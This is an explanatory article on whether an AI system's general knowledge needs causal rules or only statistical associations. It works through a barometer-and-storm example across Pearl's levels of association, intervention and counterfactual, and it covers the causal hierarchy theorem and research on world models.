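# Causal rules or statistical associations as an AI system's general knowledge, and how causal knowledge supports imagined scenarios

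## General knowledge, statistical rules and causal rules

A world model is an internal representation that a person, animal, robot or piece of software uses to predict how its surroundings will behave. A driver who brakes before a bend relies on one, and so does a robot that estimates where a cup will land before releasing it. Psychologists, roboticists and machine-learning researchers all use the term, though not always for the same thing. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines it broadly as a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and so supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

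A world model contains some facts that apply only to the current situation, such as that this cup stands near the edge of this table. It also contains general knowledge, which holds across many situations, such as that unsupported things fall and that china usually breaks when it falls on stone. A system depends on general knowledge when it meets new surroundings. A household robot, for example, cannot learn every kitchen from scratch. In Zhu's account, it should acquire reusable knowledge about objects, physical dynamics and the consequences of actions, and then adapt that knowledge to the kitchen it is in.

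This reusable knowledge could be a record of what tends to go with what, or a set of rules about what depends on what, which imply what would change if something else changed. The two often yield the same predictions for a system that only observes. Their predictions differ when the system acts, when its surroundings change, or when it has to imagine things being different.

### From general knowledge to a particular situation

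Psychologists call the representation of one particular situation a situation model. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, use restaurant visits to distinguish situation models from general knowledge. Most adults know roughly who is present at a restaurant, what objects they use and in what order things happen. This is general knowledge about a type of event. People use it to build a situation model of a single instance, such as lunch with K. at Chez Pierre on a certain Thursday. A reader who learns only that K. ordered the fish will assume there was a menu, a waiter and eventually a bill, although the text mentions none of them.

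Zwaan and Radvansky describe an experiment in which Schneider and Körkel gave children a text about a soccer match and counted how many of its ideas they could recall. Third-graders who knew soccer well recalled 54 percent, while seventh-graders who did not know the game recalled 42 percent. Zwaan and Radvansky interpret this to mean that the young experts could assemble a model of the match from knowledge they already had, while the novices had to build one almost from scratch. The result shows that general knowledge helps people build situation models, but not whether that knowledge is statistical or causal.

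Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, put the same step into mathematics. Let *K* be everything a reasoner knows, τ the problem in front of it and *A* the answer. An ideal reasoner would compute P(*A* | τ, *K*), the probability of each answer given the problem and all its background knowledge. That is usually far too costly, and wasteful too, since most of what anyone knows has no bearing on the question. So the reasoner selects a relevant part *K*′, builds from it a small model *M* of the case at hand, and reasons inside *M*:

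P(*A* | *M*) ≈ P(*A* | τ, *K*′) ≈ P(*A* | τ, *K*)

To predict a canoe race, for instance, a person might use the knowledge that stronger athletes tend to row faster and ignore nearly everything else. This knowledge can be read as a statistical rule or as a causal one. As a statistical rule, it supports a guess about a crew's speed from its strength, and vice versa. As a causal rule, it also implies that training the crew would speed up the canoe, but that adding a motor to the canoe would not make the crew stronger.

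An imagined scenario is also a situation model, but of something nobody has observed, such as tomorrow's race, a race in a snowstorm, or yesterday's race as it would have gone if the best rower had been fit. Mental simulation means running such a model forward in the mind to see what follows.

### Statistical rules

A statistical rule gives the probability of one event, *Y*, given that another, *X*, is observed. This is written P(*Y* | *X*) and equals the probability that both occur divided by the probability of *X*. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) gives the example of a shop where customers who buy toothpaste are more likely than others to buy floss. Anyone with the sales records can work out this rule and use it to decide what to stock, whatever the reason behind it.

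Statistical rules have no built-in direction. If the presence of toothpaste raises the probability of floss, it follows arithmetically that the presence of floss raises the probability of toothpaste, though the two increases can differ in size. Doctors use this when they reason from a symptom to a disease, without supposing that the symptom caused the disease.

### Causal rules and causal models

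A causal rule states how one thing depends on others, and it still holds when something outside the system sets those others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Being connected, pressing the igniter and putting the meat on are each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). By convention, the effect goes on the left and its direct causes go on the right.

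The equals sign is therefore misleading, because a causal rule has a direction. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* illustrates this with a light controlled by two switches. The light is on when both switches are up or both are down, and off otherwise. As a statement of logic, this is symmetric, because one can deduce any one of the three facts from the other two. But if both switches are up and someone pushes one down, the light goes out. The other switch does not drop to keep the light on, although that would also satisfy the formula.

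A causal model is a set of variables with a causal rule for each, together with probabilities for the background factors that the model leaves out. The grill equations, for example, have no variable for oxygen and hold only if there is enough of it. They also hold only if the igniter always works. A model of a real grill might instead give the igniter a one-in-ten chance of failing, with that probability representing the unspecified causes of failure.

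To intervene on a variable is to set it from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, there will be a low flame regardless of the knob and the igniter. In the model, "Flame = 1" replaces the equation for the flame, which Pearl writes as do(Flame = 1). Every other equation stays the same, so the meat still cooks according to the flame and the gas level still follows the knob. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably external causal process with no essential connection to human action, so a gust of wind that blows out the flame would qualify. Intervention differs from observation in what a person can infer. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on causal reasoning, a person who sees the lights on in a house infers that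 someone is home, but a person who has just switched the lights on does not.

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. For example, if a piece of meat came out well done, a counterfactual might be that it would have been rare had the flame been low. Counterfactuals keep some facts of the actual case and change others, and it can be difficult to choose which to keep. Someone who took the bus, arrived late and wonders about cycling instead will keep the weather the same but let the route change. Pearl places questions about observation, intervention and counterfactuals on three levels, which require more information at each step up.

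### The barometer and the storm

A falling barometer illustrates the difference between the two kinds of rule. The example goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses it to show how a regularity can mislead. When air pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and a storm often follows soon afterwards. Falling barometers and storms therefore go together, although neither causes the other. Air pressure is their common cause, which means a factor that influences both and so makes them correlate. Here is the example with invented numbers.

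| Event | Direct cause in the model | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Air pressure is low | none | 0.3 |
| Barometer falls | air pressure | 0.9 if pressure is low, 0.1 if not |
| Storm comes | air pressure | 0.8 if pressure is low, 0.1 if not |

The model's graph has three points and two arrows. One arrow runs from air pressure to the barometer and the other from air pressure to the storm. No arrow joins the barometer and the storm.

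Someone who kept a diary of pressure, barometer and weather for many years could extract statistical rules such as these:

- P(storm | barometer falls) is greater than P(storm | barometer does not fall).
- P(barometer falls | storm) is greater than P(barometer falls | no storm).
- P(storm | barometer falls and pressure is low) equals P(storm | pressure is low).

Once an observer knows the air pressure, the barometer reading adds nothing to the weather forecast. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this "screening off".

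The causal rules for the same three variables are:

- Pressure = *f*<sub>P</sub>(*U*<sub>P</sub>)
- Barometer = *f*<sub>B</sub>(Pressure, *U*<sub>B</sub>)
- Storm = *f*<sub>S</sub>(Pressure, *U*<sub>S</sub>)

Each *f* is a function that determines the outcome from its inputs. Each *U* stands for the background factors that the model leaves out, and the three *U*s are independent. *U*<sub>B</sub> might include a sticky mechanism or a knock against the case, and *U*<sub>S</sub> the amount of moisture in the air. The probabilities of the *U*s must reproduce the figures in the table, so that a storm comes on 80 percent of low-pressure days and 10 percent of others. More than one choice of function can reproduce these figures.

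The number 0.8 appears in both lists, but it means more in the causal one. In the diary, it is the frequency of storms on days when pressure happened to be low. In the causal rule, it is also the probability of a storm if something outside the system forced the pressure down. The barometer does not appear in the rule for the storm. P(storm | barometer falls) and P(storm | do(barometer falls)) are therefore separate quantities, and they need not be equal.

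### Where the idea came from

According to *What are mental models?*, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce suggested in 1896 that people reason by forming a diagram of a state of affairs and experimenting on it mentally. The usual starting point, however, is the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, whose book *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) describes thought in three steps. A person translates external events into symbols, derives further symbols from them by reasoning, and translates the result back into events. This lets an engineer find out whether a bridge will bear a train without building the bridge. Craik argued that an organism that carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise.

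Craik assumed that causation exists, and supposed that some causal process among excited elements in the brain would represent causality in the world. But he required a model to work in the same way as the original only "in the aspects under consideration". A mental model of a bridge has to give the right answer when the engineer changes the design. Craik also counted Lord Kelvin's tide predictor as a model. This machine of pulleys and levers added up oscillations of various frequencies until their sum matched the tide at a given place. It forecast tides very well, but it couldn't be used to work out how a new sea wall would change them. The dispute about statistical and causal knowledge is largely about whether a mind or a machine can manage with models that only forecast, as the tide predictor did.

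The tools for stating that dispute exactly came later. The biologist Sewall Wright began the mathematical study of causal models in the 1920s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed it into a general theory of intervention and counterfactuals, publishing a major book in 2000. Cognitive scientists adopted Pearl's framework as a precise version of the mental model. Internal models had a less direct history in artificial intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces that history from SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s that answered questions about toy blocks, to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had given up on internal models by the late 1980s because "the world is its own best model". Neural networks that learn their models from data later revived the idea.

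The revival has left the term vague. Kori and Russo (2026) complain in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* that it now covers three separate things: a predictor of what is likely to happen next, a representation that compresses observations into usable variables, and a causal model whose mechanisms support the analysis of interventions. A system can predict what is likely to happen next without having such a causal model.

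### The strong thesis, the weak thesis and the denial

The strong thesis holds that general knowledge must consist of causal rules, separate enough that one can change while the others stay the same. Pearl defends this position for machines, citing people's ability to imagine alternative worlds, which he credits for their inventions. His 2018 remarks on what learning machines could not do describe the machines of that time. His theoretical claim, that no amount of passive observation can by itself settle what an intervention would do, does not depend on those remarks. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reaches a similar conclusion from the engineering side, arguing that representations optimised purely for prediction often lose the modular structure that valid interventions need.

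The weak thesis is that general knowledge must contain causal information in some form. That information might be spread across the weights of a neural network, or be evident only in an agent's choices. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove that any agent that can generalise to goals requiring several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can extract this model from the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Such a model contains some causal information because it predicts the effects of the agent's actions, though it need not include a causal rule for every variable. Zhu suggests that a language model could acquire causal information from its training text, which contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences, so learning to predict the next word may teach it something about both.

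On the third view, the denial, a system that has learned statistical associations from enough varied material will predict well in any situation without representing causes. In psychology, the corresponding view is that people learn simple mappings from the features of a situation to its outcome. Shin, Hu and colleagues (2026) contrast this view with the causal account in *Constructing causal stories*. Few researchers on world models state the denial outright. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) comes closest in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, with the premise that, for a given architecture and computing budget, the diversity of the training data, not the structure of the model, limits how well a system can generalise. But the team also wants a world model to predict how the environment changes under intervention, which puts it closer to the weak thesis.

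The disagreement depends largely on what counts as statistics. A diary of barometer readings and storms contains statistics. So does a log of what happened on days when somebody pushed the needle down by hand, but its frequencies carry causal information. According to Kori and Russo, the frequency with which an outcome follows an action reveals the action's effect if someone chose the actions at random, or more generally if no unmeasured factor influenced both action and outcome. A machine that learns from records of experiments and then handles new interventions well is therefore evidence for the weak thesis and does not support the denial. It would count against the strong thesis if nobody could find separate causal rules inside it.

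Evidence about people bears less directly than Pearl assumes on whether AI systems need causal knowledge. If human general knowledge is causal, that shows one way to build a world model that works. Only theorems or tests on machines can show whether every capable system must be built the same way.

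## What statistical rules leave undetermined

Someone who keeps the diary of pressure, barometer and storms for long enough can work out every statistical rule that holds among the three, but some questions about them will still be open. Pearl's three levels show which ones, because answering a question takes information from its own level or a higher one. In Pearl's examples, the lowest level, association, covers what a symptom indicates about a disease. The next level, intervention, covers whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. The highest level, counterfactuals, includes whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache.

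The barometer model gives an answer at each level.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The barometer has fallen. How likely is a storm? | 0.66 |
| Intervention | Somebody forces the barometer to fall. How likely is a storm? | 0.31 |
| Counterfactual | The barometer fell and a storm came. Would the storm have come if somebody had held the needle still? | Yes, certainly |

### Seeing, doing and imagining

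The first answer needs only the frequencies. The barometer falls on 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 of all days when pressure is low and on 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 when it is not, for a total of 0.34. The barometer falls and a storm comes on 0.27 × 0.8 + 0.07 × 0.1 = 0.223 of all days, so the probability of a storm given a falling barometer is 0.223 / 0.34, or 0.66. The storm is likely because a falling barometer is good evidence of low pressure, raising its probability from 0.3 to 0.27 / 0.34, or 0.79.

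The second answer needs the causal graph. In the model, the probability of any combination of pressure *p*, barometer reading *b* and weather *s* is a product with one factor for each variable, conditional on that variable's direct causes:

P(*p*, *b*, *s*) = P(*p*) × P(*b* | *p*) × P(*s* | *p*)

Forcing the needle down replaces the barometer's own rule. Its factor therefore drops out, and the other two stay as they were:

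P(*p*, *s* | do(*b*)) = P(*p*) × P(*s* | *p*)

Adding up the two cases, low pressure and normal pressure, gives the probability of a storm:

P(storm | do(barometer falls)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

This is how often storms occur overall. Both calculations use the same storm probabilities, 0.8 and 0.1, and differ only in the weight they give to low pressure, which is 0.79 for someone who sees the needle fall and 0.3 for someone who pushes it.

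Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, state the general rule, the truncated factorisation product. For variables *V*<sub>1</sub> to *V*<sub>n</sub>, where *pa*<sub>i</sub> stands for the values of the direct causes of *V*<sub>i</sub>:

P(*v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v*<sub>n</sub> | do(*X* = *x*)) = the product of P(*v*<sub>i</sub> | *pa*<sub>i</sub>) over every variable except *X*, with *X* set to *x* wherever it appears

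The formula holds if the graph is right and no unmeasured factor influences two of the variables.

Predicting the effect of an action from observed associations can lead to the wrong decision. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an imaginary population in which a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to some disease. With a certain drug, every resistant person survives and everyone else dies. Without it, 70 percent of resistant people and 30 percent of the others survive. So 25 percent of the population would survive if everyone had to take the drug, and 40 percent if nobody could. But doctors usually give the drug to patients with hypertension, which only resistant people develop, so most of the people who take it are resistant. As a result, the drug looks good in the records, where 74 percent of those who take it survive, against 32 percent of those who do not.

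The third answer comes from keeping the facts of the particular day and changing only the needle. The rule for the storm has two inputs, the air pressure and the background factors *U*<sub>S</sub>. Holding the needle still changes neither, so the storm still comes. The statistical rule for a still needle gives a storm probability of 0.13, which is the share of all days with a storm but no fall in the barometer (0.087) divided by the share with no fall (0.66). That figure is correct for days when the needle stayed still by itself, most of which had normal pressure, but it would be wrong to apply it to a day that had already produced a storm.

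### Two graphs for one diary

The second and third answers both relied on the graph, and the diary does not contain the graph. Consider two candidates:

- Graph A: Barometer ← Pressure → Storm
- Graph B: Barometer → Pressure → Storm

In Graph B, the barometer controls the weather. This is wrong as meteorology, but the graph fits the diary perfectly. The barometer falls with probability 0.34. Pressure is then low with probability 0.27 / 0.34 if the barometer falls and 0.03 / 0.66 if it does not, and storms depend on pressure as before. A day with a falling barometer, low pressure and a storm then has probability 0.34 × (0.27 / 0.34) × 0.8 = 0.216. Graph A gives 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8, which is also 0.216. The other seven combinations match too, and in both graphs, once pressure is known, the barometer gives no further information about storms.

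The graphs give different probabilities of a storm when somebody pushes the needle down. Under Graph A the probability is 0.31. Under Graph B the push lowers the pressure, so the probability is 0.66, the same as when the needle falls by itself. People reject Graph B because of knowledge about barometers that they did not get from the diary.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the barometer is a typical case. They compare the true causal model of a system with other models over the same observed variables. A higher level "collapses" to a lower one, relative to the true model, if every model that matches the true one on all lower-level statements also matches it on all higher-level statements. If intervention collapsed to association, a person could correctly predict the effects of interventions from any causal model that fitted the diary, even if it was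 not the true one. They show in the causal hierarchy theorem that the set of models for which any collapse occurs has measure zero.

Measure generalises length and volume, and a single point on a line has measure zero. Here, measure zero means the probability is 0 that the levels collapse in a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models. The usual statement that the levels "almost always" stay distinct means exactly this, so exceptions can exist, just as points on a line do.

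Statistical associations never fully determine the effects of interventions. If the observed variables depend on one another in any way, there is a rival model with no arrows between them, in which one hidden factor sets them all. In the barometer example, that factor might be a passing weather front that determines the pressure, the reading and the storm. With suitable probabilities, this rival reproduces the frequencies in the diary exactly. But forcing the pressure down makes a storm 80 percent likely in the original model and leaves the probability at 31 percent in the rival. If the observed variables are all independent, a rival model can instead include an influence whose effects do not show up in the frequencies.

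The "almost" is needed only for the step from interventions to counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues give an exception in which one variable is a coin flip and another always copies it. Any model that predicts the same experimental results must contain the same copying rule, so it gives the same counterfactuals.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a version that does not depend on choosing a measure. They show that the models with a collapse form a "meagre" set, which is a topologist's term for a negligible one. It follows that no statistical test could verify that a collapse had occurred.

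The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because a single open question is enough to prevent a collapse. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. Even with no assumptions about the graph, the diary's data limit how likely a storm can be after someone pushes the needle down. On the 34 percent of days when the needle falls anyway, pushing it makes no difference, and days with both a falling needle and a storm make up 22.3 percent of all days. On the other 66 percent, the push might always bring a storm or never bring one. P(storm | do(barometer falls)) must therefore lie between 0.22 and 0.88. Graph A and Graph B give two values in that range.

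### More data and larger networks

A longer diary would not narrow the range, because the argument already assumes the frequencies are known exactly. As Thomas (2025) explains in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, a method that used only the observed frequencies would have to return two different numbers for the same input, one for each graph.

Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, measures how much information can be missing. In one family of models, a root variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and every variable in an upper layer copies it. Each variable in a lower layer is 1 only if the root and all the upper variables connected to it are 1. An observer who doesn't intervene sees all zeros or all ones, whatever the connections are. With ten variables in each layer there are 100 possible connections, so 2<sup>100</sup> models produce identical observational data. If the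 true model was picked at random, a learner with any amount of observational data has at most a 1 in 2<sup>100</sup> chance of predicting every intervention correctly. Ten interventions, one on each upper variable, would reveal the connections, because forcing an upper variable to 0 always turns the connected lower variables to 0, while the unconnected ones are still 1 half the time. Emadi built this family as a worst case, and ordinary data usually contain some independences that rule out some of the candidate graphs.

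Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) show in *The Causal-Neural Connection* that a neural network able to represent the true mechanism can still fail to learn it from observations. They define a neural causal model, in which each causal rule is a neural network and the background factors are random numbers between 0 and 1. For any causal model with finitely many possible values, some neural causal model matches it at all three levels of the causal hierarchy. But the causal hierarchy theorem applies to these models too. Training on observations only rewards a network for matching the first level, and many networks that match it perfectly predict different effects of interventions. Using a larger network doesn't solve this problem, because it can still represent these competing models as well as the true one.

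*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) shows this in trained image classifiers. Each image contained three handwritten digits. The first digit selected one of the other two, and the correct label depended on whether the selected digit was at least 5. In the training images, large digits were close to red and small digits close to green, so shape and colour always gave the same label. Networks trained on up to 60,000 images made no errors on new images of this kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' labels differed from the shape rule's on 26 percent of the edits, because the networks had learned to use colour.

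The barometer's diary contains every combination of readings, including storms with a steady needle, but the training images contained no small red digits. The networks had no evidence about such cases, and their accuracy on ordinary images did not reveal the problem.

Thomas uses the theoretical argument against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that large models converge on one shared representation of reality as the models and their training data grow. Models trained on observations could converge because their training is similar. Two of the colour-reading networks, for example, would agree about most images and both be wrong about the edited ones. This is a fair objection to treating agreement between models as evidence of causal knowledge, but it does not show that any particular large model lacks it.

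For a system that only observes, good prediction does not guarantee correct answers about interventions, so the denial fails as a general claim about such systems. The theorem does not decide between the strong and weak theses, because it concerns which information a system has, not how the system stores it.

### What experiments leave open

Experiments supply second-level information, but counterfactual questions can remain unanswered even after every possible experiment. Pearl explains that nobody can rerun the same experiment on people who received a drug, this time without giving it to them.

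Suppose an experimenter could set the air pressure at will and found, over many trials, that storms came in 80 percent of cases at low pressure and 10 percent at normal pressure. Then one day the pressure is low without the experimenter setting it, and a storm comes. How likely is it that this storm would have come at normal pressure?

We can picture the background factors *U*<sub>S</sub> as ten equally likely states, numbered 1 to 10. At low pressure, a storm comes in states 1 to 8. At normal pressure, it comes in only one state, and no experiment can reveal which, because each day has only one pressure. The actual storm came at low pressure, so that day was in one of states 1 to 8. If the state that produces a storm at normal pressure is state 1, the probability that the storm would have come at normal pressure too is 1/8, or 0.125. If it is state 9, the probability is 0, because state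 9 is not one of those eight.

To find the full range, let *q* be the probability of a day on which a storm would come at either pressure. The experimental results then fix the rest:

| Type of day | Probability |
|---|---|
| Storm at either pressure | *q* |
| Storm at low pressure only | 0.8 − *q* |
| Storm at normal pressure only | 0.1 − *q* |
| No storm at either pressure | 0.1 + *q* |

Since no probability can be negative, *q* must lie between 0 and 0.1. In the model, pressure is independent of *U*<sub>S</sub>, so each of the four types is as common on low-pressure days as on other days. Storms come on 0.8 of low-pressure days, and on a share *q* of all low-pressure days the storm would also have come at normal pressure. The answer is therefore *q* / 0.8, which can be anything from 0 to 0.125.

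If low pressure never prevents a storm that would otherwise have come, an assumption called monotonicity, then the third row of the table is zero, *q* is 0.1 and the answer is 0.125. If instead the outcome at one pressure is independent of what the outcome would have been at the other, *q* is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the answer is 0.1. An experiment could refute monotonicity by finding more storms at normal pressure than at low pressure, but no experiment could confirm it. Ibeling and Icard prove that any assumption that would allow people to infer counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones in general is impossible to verify statistically.

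The range of possible answers can be much wider. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a treatment that half of all patients survive, whether they receive it or not. In one model the treatment does nothing, and in another it saves half the patients and kills the other half. Every experiment gives the same results under both models. Yet for a patient who took the treatment and died, the probability of surviving without it is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. Emadi shows that in a system made up of many such pairs, each pair contains a yes-or-no fact that no number of experiments of this kind would reveal.

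The range can also be very narrow. If storms occurred on 99 percent of days at low pressure and 1 percent at normal pressure, the same calculation would put the answer between 0 and about 0.01. Missing counterfactual information therefore matters most where outcomes are hard to predict, as in medicine or weather, and less for a glass that falls on a stone floor.

### Other sources of causal information

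The argument against purely statistical knowledge assumes that the learner passively observes a fixed set of variables, with no restriction on which causal models are possible, but few real learners are in that position.

Time order is the most familiar extra clue. If the diary showed that pressure always drops before the needle moves, that would rule out Graph B but not the weather front, which could come before everything else. Ibeling and Icard prove that the gap between experiments and counterfactuals remains even if the order of all the variables is known. Measuring the front would help if front and pressure sometimes diverge, because an observer could then see which of the two the storms follow.

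Acting is a more powerful source of causal knowledge. Pearl notes that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with things, and planning programs learn them by trying their available actions. A few dozen pushes of the needle on random days would be enough to distinguish a storm rate of 66 percent from one of 31 percent. The theorem does not rule out using such records to answer second-level questions about the same actions. Predicting the effect of an action nobody has tried still requires a further assumption. Text can also convey the results of other people's actions.

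Variation in the training data can partly replace deliberate action. When Khanzadeh and colleagues repeated their training with a random colour for one digit in ten, the networks' error on edited digits fell to 3 percent as the number of images grew. The random colours worked as a small experiment because they broke the link between colour and size without changing the correct label.

Natural variation is harder to interpret. Suppose a second diary comes from a town where pressure is low on 60 percent of days, but the barometer and the storms respond to pressure as before. Under Graph A, only the rule for pressure differs between the towns. Under Graph B, the rules for how often the barometer falls and how pressure responds to it both differ. This favours Graph A only if we assume that a change of place usually alters few causal rules.

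Prior assumptions can settle what statistical rules leave undetermined, without any new data. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) define the field partly by its need for assumptions beyond those of statistical analysis. The truncated factorisation assumes that the graph is known, that there are no hidden common causes and that every combination of values sometimes occurs. Under these assumptions, the observed frequencies determine the effect of every intervention. Sometimes the graph need not be known in advance. Ibeling and Icard cite a result that passive data are enough to learn the whole model if it has no hidden common causes, every rule is linear and the background noise does not follow a bell curve.

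Weaker assumptions leave more undetermined. A common one is faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only where the graph implies it, and never because two influences cancel out. Emadi shows that with faithfulness, but without the graph, the missing information can still grow slightly faster than the number of variables. Even when the graph is known, hidden common causes can leave the effect of setting a variable undetermined. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with the same graph, in which *X* influences *Y* and a hidden factor influences both. The models produce the same frequencies, but setting *X* to 1 makes *Y* equal 1 with probability 5/8 in the first and 1/4 in the second.

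## How a causal model produces an imagined scenario

Experiments alone left the probability that a low-pressure storm would also have come at normal pressure anywhere between 0 and 0.125. A causal model with every rule written out gives a single answer. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, sets out the calculation in three steps:

1. Abduction: use what happened to update the probabilities of the background factors.
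2. Action: replace the rule for the variable in question with the imagined value.
3. Prediction: run the altered model forward with the updated background factors.

### Three steps for one storm

Suppose a storm comes if a front passes, or if pressure is low and the air is moist. A front passes with probability 0.1 and the air is moist with probability 7/9, independently of each other and of the pressure. With these probabilities, the rule reproduces the frequencies in the diary. At normal pressure only a front can bring a storm, so the probability of a storm is 0.1. At low pressure there is no storm only if no front passes and the air is dry, which has probability 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.2, so storms come 80 percent of the time.

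One day the pressure is low and a storm comes. The background factors could have been in four states:

| Front | Air | Probability beforehand | Storm at low pressure? | Probability given the storm | Storm at normal pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Moist | 0.078 | Yes | 0.097 | Yes |
| Yes | Dry | 0.022 | Yes | 0.028 | Yes |
| No | Moist | 0.700 | Yes | 0.875 | No |
| No | Dry | 0.200 | No | 0 | No |

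Abduction rules out the last row, which would have produced no storm, and divides the other three probabilities by 0.8 so that they add up to 1. The probability of a front rises from 0.1 to 0.125. The action step sets the pressure to normal and leaves the front and the air unchanged. In the prediction step, a storm occurs only in the first two rows, so the probability that this storm would still have occurred at normal pressure is 0.125.

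The figure would be 0.1 for a normal-pressure day about which we knew nothing else. It is higher for this day because the storm is weak evidence of a front.

The answer to a what-if question depends on the form of the causal rule as well as on the observed frequencies. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013) illustrates this with two party guests. Bob goes to 90 percent of the parties that Ann attends and 10 percent of those she misses. Tonight neither is there. If Bob misses Ann's parties only when he is ill or busy, the probability that he would have come if she had is 90 percent. But if he misses them only when he is angry with her, and then does the opposite of whatever she does, the probability is 100 percent. An angry Bob would have come tonight because Ann stayed away, so he is not angry and would have come if she had.

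### Why one rule can change while the rest stay

The action step works because the rules are local, so replacing the rule for pressure does not alter the rule for storms. The change then spreads only along the arrows. The barometer needs to be recalculated because pressure is an input to its rule, but the front does not need to be.

Local rules also save storage. In a model with twenty yes-or-no variables, an intervention can leave each variable alone, force it to yes or force it to no, which makes about 3.5 billion combinations. Twenty rules are enough to work out the result of any of them. A system without separable rules would have to store each result individually or find some other way to generalise to new combinations.

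Raw video has no such separation, because its pixels mix the properties of all the objects together. In *Counterfactual World Models via Digital Twin-conditioned Video Diffusion*, Shen, Maksutova and colleagues (2025) wanted a video generator to show what would happen if someone removed an object from a scene. They edit an object-level description of the scene instead of the pixels, and the generator works from that description. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) turns locality into a test for video models. The test changes one physical factor in a scene and compares the generated "before" and "after" videos with a matched reference pair. The generated videos should differ where the reference videos differ and nowhere else.

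### Conditioning on the altered fact

A statistical generator produces scenarios by sampling from the frequencies it has learned. To produce a scenario with a changed fact, it conditions on that fact, sampling only from cases where the fact is true. This also changes how likely the fact's causes are. If a generator trained on the barometer diary produces days with a steady needle, only 4.5 percent of them will have low pressure, compared with 30 percent if somebody held the needle still by hand.

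People make a similar distinction in ordinary language. Most accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" but reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." In Pearl's analysis, a listener judges the first sentence by adding the supposition to what they already know, including that Kennedy was killed. They judge the second by changing the model and rerunning history without Oswald's shot, so Kennedy might have survived.

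*CausalGAN* (2017) illustrates the difference between conditioning and intervening with an image generator. The researchers gave the generator a causal graph in which a person's sex influences whether they have a moustache. When they conditioned on a moustache, the generator produced only men. When they set the moustache by intervention, it produced both men and women with moustaches, although it had never seen a woman with one in training. The result shows that a generator can use a causal rule supplied by researchers, but not that it can find one itself.

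The error can be less obvious. Luedtke and Fukumizu (2025), in *DoubleGen*, asked what a collection of celebrity photographs would look like if everyone in it smiled. A generator trained only on the smiling faces gives the wrong answer, because the smiling celebrities differ from the rest in other ways. Women make up 65 percent of them but 58 percent of the whole collection, and 56 percent wear lipstick against 47 percent overall. The remedy is to restore each combination of traits *x* to its share of the whole population:

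P(picture if everyone smiled) = the sum over *x* of P(picture | smiling, *x*) × P(*x*)

This works if *x* includes everything that affects both smiling and the rest of the picture, and if people with each combination of traits sometimes smile.

Conditioning on a variable and intervening on it give the same probabilities for its consequences if the variable and those consequences have no common cause. Pressure has no causes in the weather model, so the probability of a storm is 0.1 whether someone observes normal pressure or sets the pressure to normal.

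Agreement about a case that has already happened requires more, because the actual outcome may reveal something about the background factors. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, show what goes wrong when a system ignores that outcome. Driving world models generate video of the road ahead from recent footage and a planned manoeuvre. Developers have presented such videos as answers to what would have happened if the car had braked or accelerated. But the models do not receive the footage recorded after the decision, so if a red car then came out of a side street, they have no information that would lead them to include it.

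The researchers built 186 test cases in a simulator that could replay the same events with a different manoeuvre. They scored each generated video from 0, if it resembled a run without the event, to 1, if it matched the true replay. On one measure of image similarity, two existing models, Vista and DrivingWorld, averaged 0.38 and 0.31. When the researchers transferred what the camera had recorded into the new viewpoint and let the same models fill in the gaps, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. But the other vehicles followed fixed scripts, so the test does not cover how drivers would have reacted to the new manoeuvre.

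### From equations to simulation programs

A few equations are enough for the weather example, but they are awkward for describing colliding balls or a person finding a route through a building. A computer program can handle such cases by calculating each state of the scene from the one before. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, treat such programs as causal models. To intervene on a variable, they set its value at the start and run the program, ignoring every instruction that would change it.

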